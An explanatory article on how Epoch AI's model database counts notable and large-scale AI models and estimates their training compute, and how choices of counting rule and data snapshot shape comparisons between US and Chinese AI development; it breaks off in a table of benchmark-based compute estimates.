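# Epoch AI's comparison of US and Chinese AI models by number and training compute

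## How the database defines a notable model, its training compute and its country

Epoch AI, an independent nonprofit research institute active since 2021, tracks the development of AI and maintains a free public database of AI models going back to 1950. Each entry lists the model's developer, the developer's country or countries, the release date and, where Epoch can find or estimate it, the training compute. Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, that a computer carries out while the model learns from data.

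People use this database to compare how many models the United States and China have each produced and how much compute the largest ones took. The most prominent of these users is Stanford University's AI Index, an annual statistical survey of the field. Both comparisons depend on which models count, what to do when a developer doesn't disclose its compute, and which country to credit when a model has developers in two. Epoch has changed its criteria for which models count over the years, and its charts follow different rules for crediting models with developers in two countries.

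### One table and its subsets

The database started as the data behind *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, a 2022 study by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, and Epoch AI has added to it since. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model qualifies if it has reliable documentation and a learning component, and if its makers actually trained it. The rules therefore admit the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first neural learning machines, but not a theoretical treatise on the same kind of machine. The table held 3,545 models on June 13, 2026.

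Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines the subsets of this table that most figures in circulation come from. Notable models meet at least one of a list of criteria. Large-scale models took at least 10^23 FLOP to train, roughly the scale of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. Frontier models were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out, although Epoch's guide to the data fields gives the cutoff as five. Epoch's staff added the other models in the full dataset after coming across them in other projects, such as work on AI for biology.

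The notable and large-scale subsets overlap, but neither contains the other. In October 2024, when Epoch still published them separately, *Large-Scale AI Models* (Epoch AI, 2024) counted over 200 large-scale models and over 800 notable ones. A large-scale model appeared in both databases only if it also met the notability criteria. A country whose companies train many large models that few people cite or use therefore looks stronger in the large-scale count than in the notable one.

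Until July 22, 2025, the documentation covered only notable models, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*. In older writing, "the Epoch database" often means only the notable models.

### What makes a model notable

Epoch AI currently marks a model as notable if it meets any one of these:

- more than 5,000 citations;
- a training compute cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater;
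- more than one million monthly active users;
- state-of-the-art performance at the time;
- historical significance on a par with the above;
- equal notability in the judgment of Epoch's staff.

The cost threshold is $1 million until some model has cost more than $100 million to train. After that, it is 1% of the highest training cost so far, so it rises with each new record. Epoch puts the training cost of Llama 2-70B, a language model that Meta released in July 2023, at $1,102,561 and lists cost among its grounds for notability. Measured against any later model that cost more than about $110 million, Llama 2-70B would no longer qualify on cost, though it has three other grounds. It is unclear from the criteria whether Epoch rechecks old entries against the newest record.

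The state-of-the-art criterion takes more judgment to apply. The usual evidence is a top result on a recognised benchmark. A benchmark is a standard test, and it counts as recognised if it has at least 100 citations, has at least ten submissions from three or more research groups, or was published in a reputable peer-reviewed venue. Epoch also accepts other convincing evidence. For example, it counted the weather model GraphCast based on a comparison with other models on a weather database that is not itself a benchmark. Staff can also use their discretion to include a model that tops no ranking but offers the best performance for its price on an important task.

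Some of the criteria for a notable model have changed since the first wave of US–China comparisons. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, last recorded as edited in February 2024, set the citation threshold at 1,000 and listed only four criteria (benchmark results, citations, historical relevance and use). Epoch AI had added high training cost by October 2024. The citation threshold has since risen to 5,000, but the changelog has no entry for the increase, and Epoch AI's main page for the data still gave 1,000 in July 2026. Two editions of a model count may therefore have used different citation thresholds.

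New models have to qualify as notable through benchmarks, cost, users or discretion, because 5,000 citations take time to accumulate. When Epoch AI studied the growth of Chinese training compute in January 2025, it used the full dataset instead of the notable subset. It explained that Chinese models had been less likely to qualify as notable, which means the subset underrepresents them.

Epoch can only assess models it knows about. Its staff follow news coverage, lab announcements and benchmarks, and run an automated web search every week. Well-known models usually enter the database within days, but lesser-known ones sometimes take months. Epoch says it has made a focused effort on Chinese models but that its coverage of them may still be worse, because its team has more trouble finding models through Chinese-language documents and websites. It expects the problem to be small among the very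 largest models. The problem is more likely to affect a count of all notable models, because the borderline cases in that count are obscure models.

When a developer releases a family of related models, Epoch prefers to enter only the version that used the most compute, and adds others if they are notable in their own right. A company that publishes one model in eight sizes will therefore typically have one entry in the database.

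### How Epoch arrives at training compute

Sometimes a developer publishes the compute figure and Epoch copies it. For the rest, Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes three methods.

Epoch's preferred one is to count the operations. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has a number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. When the model makes a prediction (the forward pass), each parameter costs about two operations per token. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards (the backward pass) costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

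training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens × passes through the data

Mixture-of-experts models use only part of their network for each token, and only that part counts toward their training compute.

The second method estimates training compute from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the peak speed of each chip, and the utilization, which is the fraction of that peak the chips achieved. Utilization is typically 30 to 50% in large training runs. It is the least certain input because developers often do not report it, and Epoch then has to use a value from comparable models.

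Llama 2-70B allows both calculations, and Epoch AI's *Records* uses it as the worked example. The model has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it once through 2 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

Meta also reported 1,720,320 hours of processor time on Nvidia A100 chips, which peak at about 312 trillion operations per second. With an assumed utilization of 40%:

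1,720,320 hours × 3,600 seconds × (311.84 × 10^12) × 0.40 = 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP

The two answers are within 9% of each other, which is about as close as such estimates get. The hardware method would have given 5.8 × 10^23 at 30% utilization and 9.7 × 10^23 at 50%. Even when the chip type and hours are known exactly, the usual range of utilization changes the result by a factor of 1.7.

Both methods need facts that many leading developers no longer publish. As a last resort, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each of many benchmarks, it fits a curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute it knows, and reads off the compute at which a typical model would have reached the same score. It then checks whether the estimate changes much when it leaves out some of the benchmarks. In the January 2025 study, Epoch AI estimated the compute of eleven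 models this way, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found that these models made no noticeable difference to the main results.

This method assumes that laboratories get similar scores from the same compute, which a comparison of countries might be meant to test. If one laboratory gets better scores than others from the same compute, the curve will overestimate how much compute it used. Epoch tries to limit this error by fitting only to models of similar efficiency, and warns against using these estimates to analyze how compute relates to benchmark performance.

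Each entry carries a confidence grade, which stands for a 90% interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. OpenAI's GPT-4 falls in the last group, because the estimate rests on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. A Speculative interval spans nearly a thousandfold from bottom to top. (The grade covers a model's parameter count and dataset size too, and reflects whichever of the three is least certain, so the compute figure may be better than its label.)

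Epoch also does not adjust training compute for numerical precision. It counts an operation on 16-bit numbers the same as one on 32-bit numbers, though the 16-bit operation takes fewer computing resources.

How much of the table do these methods manage to fill? Epoch AI gives the coverage of each field in an undated count of 3,731 models:

| Field | Models with an entry | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Country of the developing organization | 3,640 | 98% |
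| Authors | 2,713 | 73% |
| Training compute | 1,429 | 38% |
| At least one notability criterion | 1,128 | 30% |
| Training cost | 225 | 6% |

The database lists a country for nearly every model, but training compute is missing for six in ten, so a comparison of compute is less complete than a count of models by country. The compute figures are not missing at random, because commercial developers have reasons for withholding them that universities lack. These shares are for the full dataset, which includes minor models, and may differ for the notable subset.

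### Which country gets the credit

The database has a single field for geography, "Country (of organization)", which is based on the model's developer. The field can list several countries and also has a "Multinational" value for organizations that belong to more than one. How a chart uses these values depends on who makes it.

In its chart of large-scale models, Epoch AI assigns each model to the country where its developer is headquartered, so a model from an American firm's Beijing laboratory would count as American. A model with several developers goes to their country if they share one. If they come from different countries, the model goes into a separate "Multinational" category and isn't counted in any national total. (The table also uses "Multinational", but for a kind of organization rather than a kind of team.)

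In the January 2025 compute study, Epoch AI used a more inclusive test. It labeled a model "Developed in China" if at least one of its developers had its headquarters in the People's Republic of China, and "Not developed in China" otherwise. The second group includes the United States, France, Britain, South Korea and all other countries, so the study compares China with the rest of the world. People who cite it for a gap between the US and China are going slightly beyond what it measured.

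The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, assigns a model to a country if the paper introducing it has at least one author affiliated with an institution there. A model whose paper has authors in three countries can therefore be counted three times.

Dror Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* adds up compute instead of models. To avoid counting the same FLOP twice, he divides a model's compute equally among its countries, regardless of how many partners each country has. If two Chinese universities and one American university develop a model together, he assigns half of its compute to each country.

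Three cases show how much the results of these rules can differ. The first is a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The second is an imagined joint project of one American and one Chinese university. The third is a model from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which is based in London and which the database lists under both the US and the UK.

| Rule | DeepSeek | US–Chinese university project | Google DeepMind |
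|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, large-scale chart | China | Multinational | UK by headquarters, or Multinational if both listed countries count |
| Epoch AI, compute study | Developed in China | Developed in China | Not developed in China |
| Stanford HAI | China | One for the US and one for China | One for the US and one for the UK, as the rule reads |
| Poleg | All compute to China | Half to the US, half to China | Half to the US, half to the rest of the world |

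DeepSeek is easy to assign to a country, as are most models from a single company in a single country, which is why the rules agree as often as they do. Depending on the rule, the university project can count as Chinese, as half Chinese, for both countries or for neither. Joint academic projects like this were a larger part of the field ten years ago than they are now (industry produced over 90% of the notable models of 2025), so the choice of rule should affect historical totals more than recent ones.

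Google DeepMind complicates the comparison because it is large. Poleg's rule removes half the compute of every model it makes from the American total. The headquarters rule would remove all of it if DeepMind's home is taken to be London rather than Google's head office in California. The AI Index does not seem to follow its own rule here. Stanford HAI lists one British notable model for 2025 and twelve from Google, including DeepMind's work. If authors in London earned Britain a share of each paper, its count should be well above one. The AI Index most likely credits these models to the United States alone.

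More generally, it is doubtful that anyone is checking authors, because many commercial models have no conventional paper. Stanford HAI's author rule, as worded, can't be used to assign a country to a model without one. Epoch accepts an announcement post or a news article as documentation, and more than a quarter of its entries list no authors. The database also has no field for where an author works. Unless Stanford's staff look up affiliations themselves, a count "by author" from this data can only be a count by organization, in which a model is counted more than once if its organizations are in different countries.

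The same doubt applies to another popular version of the data. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2025) describes its figures as showing the location of the authors' "primary organization", but according to its processing note, one model can count for several countries. The August 2026 version also lists "Multinational" as a place, which neither method of counting would require.

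That list has separate entries for Hong Kong and China, as does the AI Index, which gives Hong Kong one notable model in 2025. Epoch's compute study refers only to the People's Republic. Hong Kong is legally part of it, so a literal reading would make a Hong Kong university's model Chinese, though Epoch does not spell this out. The classification makes little difference to the count for a single recent year. The AI Index lists one 2025 model from Hong Kong Polytechnic University and one from a research institute that the Chinese University of Hong Kong runs in Shenzhen, on the mainland, and the second presumably counts for China. More models are affected over a longer period. The Chinese University of Hong Kong alone had ten notable models between 2014 and 2025, and whether they add to China's total depends on who else worked on them and which chart is used.

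## How many models each country has produced

The United States leads one of the two widely used counts of AI models, the AI Index's count of notable models released in the previous year. The index comes out each spring, and the United States has ranked first in each of the last three editions. China leads the other count, Epoch AI's running total of large-scale models, where it moved ahead in early 2025. The size of the American lead depends on the date of the data. China's lead depends on which country is credited with Google DeepMind's models.

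### Notable models, year by year

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* listed 61 notable models from the United States and 15 from China for 2023. France came third with 8. The 2025 edition listed 40 from the United States and 15 from China for 2024. The 2026 edition listed 50 from the United States and 30 from China for 2025, but Stanford HAI later revised that chapter with newer data.

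| Release year | Date of the data | US | China | US models per Chinese model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Published April 2024 | 61 | 15 | 4.1 |
| 2024 | March 17, 2025 | 40 | 15 | 2.7 |
| 2025 | February 12, 2026 | 50 | 30 | 1.7 |
| 2025, revised | April 22, 2026 | 59 | 35 | 1.7 |

From top to bottom, America's lead seems to fall from four to one to less than two to one. But each row comes from a different snapshot, a copy of the database from a particular day, and Epoch goes on adding models to a year long after the year has ended. Stanford HAI's charts of how developers released their models also give worldwide totals, which show how much the counts grow:

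| Snapshot | Models from 2023 | Models from 2024 | Models from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 17, 2025 | 105 | 61 | – |
| February 12, 2026 | 119 | 98 | 95 |
| April 22, 2026 | 119 | 98 | 102 |

In eleven months, backfilling (adding models for years already past) raised the 2024 total by 37, or 61%.

Stanford HAI wrote in its 2026 report that releases had declined in every major geographic area in 2025, even though its counts of 50 US and 30 Chinese models were higher than the previous edition's 40 and 15. The decline is relative to the revised counts for 2024. Worldwide, the count fell from 98 models to 95.

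Stanford HAI revised its chapter ten weeks later, after Epoch had added seven models for 2025. The total now rises from 98 in 2024 to 102 in 2025, but the chapter still contains the sentence about a decline. For that sentence to be true of both countries, the United States would need at least 60 models in 2024 and China at least 36, which leaves two of the 98 for all other countries. The first count for 2024 already included three from France and one each from Canada, Israel, Saudi Arabia and South Korea. Models counted for more than one country could explain the discrepancy, but it's more likely that nobody updated the sentence.

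The 2025 edition had a similar problem. Stanford HAI reported that all major areas had released fewer models in 2024 than in 2023, and suggested larger training runs, more complex technology and the difficulty of finding new approaches as possible causes. The worldwide count fell from 105 to 61, or 42%, in the data available at the time, but from 119 to 98, or 18%, in the later data. More than half of the reported decline was due to models that Epoch had not yet added.

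The counts for some older years have fallen instead. Between the 2025 and 2026 editions, the combined total for 2016 through 2020 fell from 285 to 259, and the total for 2018 fell from 51 to 37. Google's total since 2014 rose by only 4, although it had 12 new models in 2025, so at least eight of its older models must have been removed. Epoch raised its citation threshold, which would have this effect if the change came between the two editions. Stanford HAI also warns that its totals by release type may not match its other totals exactly.

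The number of models credited to each country can change even when few models are added. Between February and April 2026, the total for 2025 rose by 7 models, but the number of country credits in Stanford HAI's chart rose by 18, from 89 to 107. The United States gained nine, reaching 59, China gained five, reaching 35, South Korea gained three and Singapore gained one. In February there were fewer credits than models, so at least six models had no country in the chart. Some of the US and Chinese increases probably came from filling in or changing the countries of models already on the list.

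### Whether China's count doubled

According to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), China's count "doubled from 15 the previous year" while America's grew more modestly. Fudan University's *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026) makes a similar comparison for the year before, when the ratio of US to Chinese models "shifted to" 40 to 15 from 61 to 15. Both compare first-published figures from different editions of the AI Index. The 15 for 2023 was already out of date by then. Stanford HAI wrote in 2025 that China had released fewer models in 2024 than in 2023, and the 2024 figure was 15, so the revised 2023 figure must have been at least 16.

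The claim that China's count doubled compares 15 models for 2024, a figure from March 2025, with 30 for 2025, a figure from February 2026. Between those dates, Epoch added 37 models to its 2024 count, so China's count doubled only if none of them were Chinese. The 2026 report charts the revised 2024 counts by country but prints numbers only for 2025, so the evidence of how many of the added models were Chinese is indirect, and it is mixed.

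If Stanford HAI was right in February that both countries' counts fell in 2025, China had at least 31 notable models in 2024 and the United States at least 51. The revisions would then have added at least 16 models to China's 2024 count, and its decline in 2025 would have been slight.

It is hard to find that many Chinese additions in the counts by organization, though. Alibaba's total since 2014 rose from 14 to 25 between the two editions, and Tsinghua University's rose from 22 to 26, but the 11 and 4 models they released in 2025 account for the whole increase. Nvidia, an American company, gained ten models from earlier years. The extra Chinese models may have come from smaller developers, or removals may have offset some additions, but the sentence about a decline may also never have been true of China.

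A middle assumption is that the 37 additions were split between countries in the same proportions as the original 61 models, about a quarter of which were Chinese. That would give the United States about 64 models for 2024 and China about 24. On the February data, China's count would then have grown by about 25% in 2025 and America's would have fallen by 22%. On the April data, China's would have grown by 45% and America's would have fallen by 8%. China's count therefore fell well short of doubling, and America's is more likely to have fallen than grown.

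The two early counts in the press comparison probably missed different shares of their year's models. Epoch had counted 61 models for 2024 eleven weeks after that year ended, and 95 for 2025 only six weeks after it ended. The 2024 total later reached 98, so the two years probably had similar output, and Epoch was quicker to find the models from 2025.

### What moves the count besides output

A few companies account for much of each country's total. In the February 2026 snapshot, OpenAI had 19 notable models for 2025 (38% of the American total), Google had 12, and Alibaba had 11 (37% of the Chinese total). Different sizes of the same model rarely add to the count, but successive releases do, so a company that releases a new model every two months can have six entries in a year, while one that puts the same work into a single release has one. If OpenAI had released only as many notable models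 as Anthropic (7), the American total would have been 38 instead of 50.

The threshold for the cost criterion rises with the cost of the most expensive model to date, which probably lowers China's count. If the record is $300 million, a $2 million model does not meet the criterion, although it would have a few years earlier. The models that used the most compute are American, so the most expensive ones probably are too, and each new record raises the threshold for models from every country. A model below the threshold can still be included for its benchmark results or heavy use.

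Citations take years to accumulate, so the first count of a year's models includes very few from universities. When Stanford HAI published its 2025 report, Epoch had identified no notable 2024 model from academia alone, but Stanford HAI cautioned that this did not mean there were none. It is unclear which country's count will rise more as citations accumulate. In the 2026 report, Tsinghua and Stanford University have 26 notable models each since 2014.

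Staff discretion and uneven coverage are harder to measure. Another list, Stanford's Ecosystem Graphs, provides some evidence of how large a gap in coverage can be. It tracks foundation models (broad models that developers adapt to many tasks). In its 2024 report, Stanford HAI used the list to count 109 US foundation models and 20 Chinese ones for 2023, and warned that it might underreport China's. Epoch's later data includes about 45 Chinese models from 2023 that took more than 10^23 FLOP to train. Most models of that size are language models, which are normally foundation models, so Stanford's list probably missed more than half of China's.

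### The running total of large-scale models

Epoch AI writes in the caption to its chart of large-scale models that over half were developed in the United States and a quarter in China, with 45 in the European Union and 42 in the United Kingdom. Subtracting some of the figures in the data under the caption gives a different result.

The last values in the table, for early September 2025, are 169 for China, 320 for the United States, 383 for "Multinational", 444 for "Other" and 453 for the United Kingdom. Britain has clearly not produced more large-scale models than the United States. Its column also starts at 1 and goes up to 2, 3, 4 and 5 on successive release dates, which is how a running total of all models would behave. The series must be stacked for drawing, with each one including those below it. Subtracting the series below gives each group's own count:

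| Group | Value in the table | Own count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 169 | 169 | 37% |
| United States | 320 | 151 | 33% |
| Multinational | 383 | 63 | 14% |
| Other single countries | 444 | 61 | 13% |
| United Kingdom | 453 | 9 | 2% |

(The table has fractions because Epoch smooths the curves, so the counts here are rounded.)

Unlike the AI Index editions, these figures all come from one version of the data, so the years are comparable with each other:

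| Models released by | China | US | All others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 4 | 12 | 28 | 44 |
| End of 2023 | 49 | 50 | 64 | 163 |
| End of 2024 | 107 | 109 | 113 | 329 |
| Early September 2025 | 169 | 151 | 133 | 453 |

China caught up with the United States in 2023, when it added about 45 models and the United States added about 38. The two countries traded the lead during 2024, and China has stayed ahead since late January 2025. In the first eight months of 2025, China added about 62 models and the United States about 42.

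The caption differs because part of it is out of date. In October 2024, Epoch AI's page had two identical sentences about the United States and China, but it listed 14 models for the European Union and 6 for the United Kingdom. Epoch AI has since updated the European figures but not the shares.

The shares were probably more accurate when Epoch wrote them, because its list had fewer Chinese models then. The October 2024 page counted 221 large-scale models, and a quarter of that is about 55. The 2025 table has about 300 models released by the same date, including about 99 Chinese and 101 American ones. Epoch has therefore found more than 40 additional Chinese models from that period. In 2024 it was already searching for large models in fifteen languages besides English, with particular attention to Chinese sources, according to Our World in Data.

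The attribution rule probably explains the other mismatch, which is in the number of British models. The caption's count was 6 in October 2024, close to the table's count of about 7 for that date, but it is now 42, compared with 9 in the table. Most likely, the caption now includes every model with a British developer, while the table puts those with developers in several countries under "Multinational". Google DeepMind, which the database lists under both Britain and the United States, would account for many of the 33 extra models.

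The statement that over half of the models are American is false however multinational models are attributed. Even if all 63 were counted as American, the United States would have 214 of 453 models, or 47%. China's share can't be a quarter either, since it has 37% without any multinational models.

But the rule can change which country comes first. China led by 18 models in September 2025. The United States would be ahead again if at least 19 of the 63 multinational models came from Google DeepMind and the chart counted them under Google's home country.

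Missing compute figures are a second reason to doubt the Chinese lead. The chart includes only models whose compute is known or estimated. In October 2024, Epoch AI knew of 94 others that had probably passed the threshold but had no confirmed figure. It named two American models, Anthropic's Claude 3 and OpenAI's video generator Sora, as examples of what a list limited to known compute leaves out. Many Chinese developers publish the parameter and token counts needed for an estimate, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have largely stopped doing so. The large-scale count is therefore likely to understate US output, unlike the notable count, which is likely to understate China's.

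The threshold also stays fixed while computing gets cheaper. Our World in Data puts the cost of training a model with 10^23 FLOP at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, which many mid-sized companies can afford. A model just over the threshold counts as much as one that took a thousand times the compute, so the total mostly reflects how many organizations in a country train fairly large models.

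Counts that include 2026 are still partial. Our World in Data updated its version of the large-scale series on August 19, 2026 and marks that year as incomplete. It can count one model for several countries, so its national totals aren't directly comparable with those from Epoch's chart. The AI Index would normally publish its first count of notable models from 2026 in spring 2027, and that number will rise afterwards if Epoch's coverage of 2026 is like its coverage of earlier years.

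## How much compute each country's models were trained with

China has released more large-scale models than the United States, but the biggest American training runs have used several times as much compute as the biggest Chinese ones. Epoch AI's January 2025 study implies that the gap was about eightfold at the time and growing. Estimates for models released later in 2025 put the gap between 4 and 33 times, depending on which American model is compared. Most of the American estimates are now very uncertain.

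### The January 2025 study

Epoch AI started from all 2,361 models in its database on January 7, 2025, because Chinese models had been less likely to count as notable. It then narrowed them down in four steps:

1. It dropped models without a publication date or a compute figure, which left 485 developed in China and 1,748 developed elsewhere.
2. It removed two Go-playing programs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, as outliers. It also removed models that someone had fine-tuned separately from an existing model, to avoid counting the same compute twice.
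3. In each group it kept the rolling top 10, meaning the models that were among the group's ten largest by training compute when they came out.
4. From these it kept the language and multimodal models released since 2018. That left 49 from China and 60 from elsewhere.

The order of the last two steps matters because, before 2020, language models were still small compared with the largest AI systems of other kinds. Ranking all models first kept those early language models out of the trend.

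(The first step probably didn't remove every model without a compute figure. It left 2,233 models, while Epoch's later and larger table has compute figures for only 1,429. The result would be the same either way, because a model without a figure can't be ranked.)

Epoch then fitted a trend line to each group on a logarithmic scale, where a straight line means growth by a constant factor each year. Each line could have one breakpoint, a month in which the growth rate changes, with or without an upward jump. Epoch tried every month that left at least ten models on each side. It chose among the candidate fits mainly with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. To get 90% confidence intervals, it repeated the procedure on 1,000 random resamplings of the data.

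The best fit for China had a breakpoint in October 2021, after which compute grew 2.9× a year. The best fit for the rest of the world was a single line with growth of 4.8× a year. Epoch also reported how the rates change under other reasonable choices:

| Method | China, growth per year | Elsewhere, growth per year | Gap widens per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.9× | 4.8× | 1.7× |
| Only the largest model at any time | 3.1× | 4.2× | 1.4× |
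| Fit with the lowest BIC, no other tests | 3.5× | 4.3× | 1.2× |

The gap widens in every row, but at very different speeds.

Epoch expressed the gap as a lag of about two years, the time China's trend would need to reach the level of the trend elsewhere in January 2025. At China's growth rate of 2.9× a year, a two-year lag means a gap of about 8× (2.9²). The lag is shorter when measured backward, because the trend elsewhere grew 4.8× a year and had been at China's January 2025 level about 16 months earlier. The lowest-BIC fit gives a forward lag of 1.5 years and a gap of about 6.5×.

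If the main trends had continued, the gap would have grown from 8× in January 2025 to about 14× in January 2026 and 23× by January 2027. The lowest-BIC fit is also defensible, and on that fit the gap would reach only 10× by January 2027, less than half as large.

All of these figures compare China with the rest of the world. The gap between China and the United States alone would be the same or smaller, because any French or British models removed from the top ten would be replaced by models that used less compute. The difference is probably small, since most of the largest models outside China are American.

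### Individual models since then

The table below lists some of the largest models released since the study, along with DeepSeek-V3, which came out shortly before it. The first four estimates come from Epoch AI and include its confidence grades. The other two are calculated here from the number of parameters each model uses per token.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
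|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek, China | December 2024 | 3.4 × 10^24 | Confident |
| Grok 4 | xAI, US | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI, US | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba, China | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 | Speculative |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek, China | 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | Parameters and tokens |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, China | July 2026 | about 1–2 × 10^25 | Parameters and assumed tokens |

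Grok 4 took 33 times as much compute to train as Qwen3-Max, and GPT-5 took 4.4 times as much. Relative to DeepSeek-V3, they took 147 and 19 times as much. The main trend from the January study implies a gap of about 12× for September 2025, which is between the two Qwen3-Max ratios, but a range from 4 to 33 would be consistent with almost any trend.

Even the order of the models by training compute is uncertain, because an estimate graded Speculative can be off by a factor of about 30 in either direction, while the estimates for GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max differ by a factor of only 4.4.

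The gap between the countries also depends on which models are compared, because the models trained with the most compute are not always the best. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes Grok 3 and Grok 4 as probably inefficient for their size, and suggests that Doubao-pro, a large model from the Chinese company ByteDance, may be too. Comparing the largest training runs shows how much compute each country's companies were able and willing to put into one model. Comparing the best models currently gives a smaller gap because it leaves Grok out.

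For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the developer has published what the calculation needs. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens:

6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) = 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

This estimate for V4-Pro is 3% below 10^25, and it leaves out post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. In that stage, DeepSeek trained separate expert models for mathematics, coding and other areas, then combined them into one. Epoch's figure for DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, is 18% higher than its figure for V3. A similar increase would put V4-Pro at about 1.1 × 10^25.

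Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, but Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists only 104 billion as active for each token. Its training compute depends on that smaller number and on how many tokens it was trained on. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that K3's predecessor was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. K3 would have taken 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train on that many tokens, or 2.1 × 10^25 on the 33 trillion used for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Even the higher figure is less than a third of the estimate for GPT-5 and about a twenty-fourth of the estimate for Grok 4, although both American models came out about a year earlier.

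In April 2026, before Kimi K3 came out, Epoch AI wrote that the gap in training compute between the US and China had grown, "though not dramatically so".

### Models above 10^25 FLOP

A threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a hundred times higher than Epoch's threshold for large-scale models. It is about half the estimated compute of GPT-4, and the EU's AI Act imposes additional requirements on models above it. In mid-2025, Epoch AI published a list of 33 models that it believed to be over the threshold. By developer, they divide as follows:

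| Country of developer | Models |
|---|---|
| United States | 20 |
| United States and United Kingdom (Google DeepMind) | 6 |
| China | 4 |
| France | 2 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1 |

The Chinese models are ByteDance's Doubao-pro, Huawei's Pangu Ultra, and GLM-4 and GLM-4-Plus from the company now called Z.ai. The United States had either 5 or 6.5 times as many models as China, depending on how Google DeepMind is counted. At the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, the two countries had similar totals, with China slightly ahead because of models that are large by ordinary standards but well below the frontier.

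The list is now out of date. Qwen3-Max would bring China's total to five, and Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro could bring it to seven. The American total has also grown, by at least two models (Grok 4 and GPT-5) and almost certainly by many more. According to Epoch AI, developers worldwide announced about two models a month over the threshold in 2024.

In February 2025, xAI's Grok 3 became the first model that Epoch AI estimated was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI extrapolated that there would be around 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027. The highest estimate for a Chinese model on the mid-2025 list is 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, for GLM-4-Plus.

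The Chinese figures do not show steady growth. Doubao-pro, at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, was already on the list in mid-2025. At 2.9× growth a year, the largest Chinese run would have reached about 7 × 10^25 FLOP by mid-2026, at least three times the estimate for Kimi K3. Either growth in China's largest runs has slowed, or the largest runs are no longer visible to outsiders. The second is plausible because Alibaba offers Qwen3-Max only as a paid service and has shown signs of moving further toward closed releases.

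The way Epoch compiled the list may also have favored the United States. Eight of the 33 models have no compute figure, and all eight come from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Epoch included them because they performed well and their developers had enough hardware. The Chinese video generators Kling and Seedance also performed well, but Epoch judged from the available hardware that they were probably below the threshold. It put them instead among 22 models that it could not confidently rule out.

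That may well be the right judgment for each model. But it means the list is partly based on the assumption that Chinese companies have less hardware, so it isn't independent evidence that they do.

### Undisclosed and inferred compute

Epoch AI's table of models through December 2025 lists training compute as "Unknown" for GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the flagship models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released in November 2025. The table does give figures, which Epoch grades as accurate to within a factor of ten, for Chinese models from the same autumn, such as Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. A comparison based on this table therefore matches recent Chinese models with older American ones or with xAI's.

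Stanford HAI concludes in its 2026 report that American models still use the most compute, but adds that this "cannot be fully substantiated" for recent years, because American developers have not reported their figures.

Missing estimates matter even more in totals of training compute. Poleg finds that the United States and China together account for nearly all of the estimated compute in Epoch's notable models as of August 2026. Grok 4 adds as much to such a total as 33 models with Qwen3-Max's training compute, while a model without an estimate adds nothing. The American share in a given year can therefore depend heavily on whether Epoch has an estimate for one or two models.

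Some of the available American figures are guesses based on other guesses. Epoch AI put Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, reasoning that it was larger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was probably similar in compute to GPT-4. Revisions can also be substantial. The estimate for Grok 3 fell from 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP in the mid-2025 list to 3.5 × 10^26 in the later table.

Outsiders' guesses about newer models are even less reliable. In a discussion of *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents*, one commenter guessed that Kimi K3 had about 65 billion active parameters, but the true number was 104 billion. The same commenter put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 650 billion, which would be consistent with Anthropic's prices at an assumed profit margin. If that is right and both models were trained on the same number of tokens, Opus 4.8 took about six times as much compute as Kimi K3. If Anthropic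 also increased the number of tokens in proportion to the model's size, Opus 4.8 took about 39 times as much.

For other models, Epoch AI inferred compute from benchmark scores, so the figures are partly a measure of ability. It tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, leaving each out of the fit and then estimating it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The errors for the three Chinese models in the test all went in the same direction:

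| Model left out | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate from benchmarks (FLOP) | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6× |
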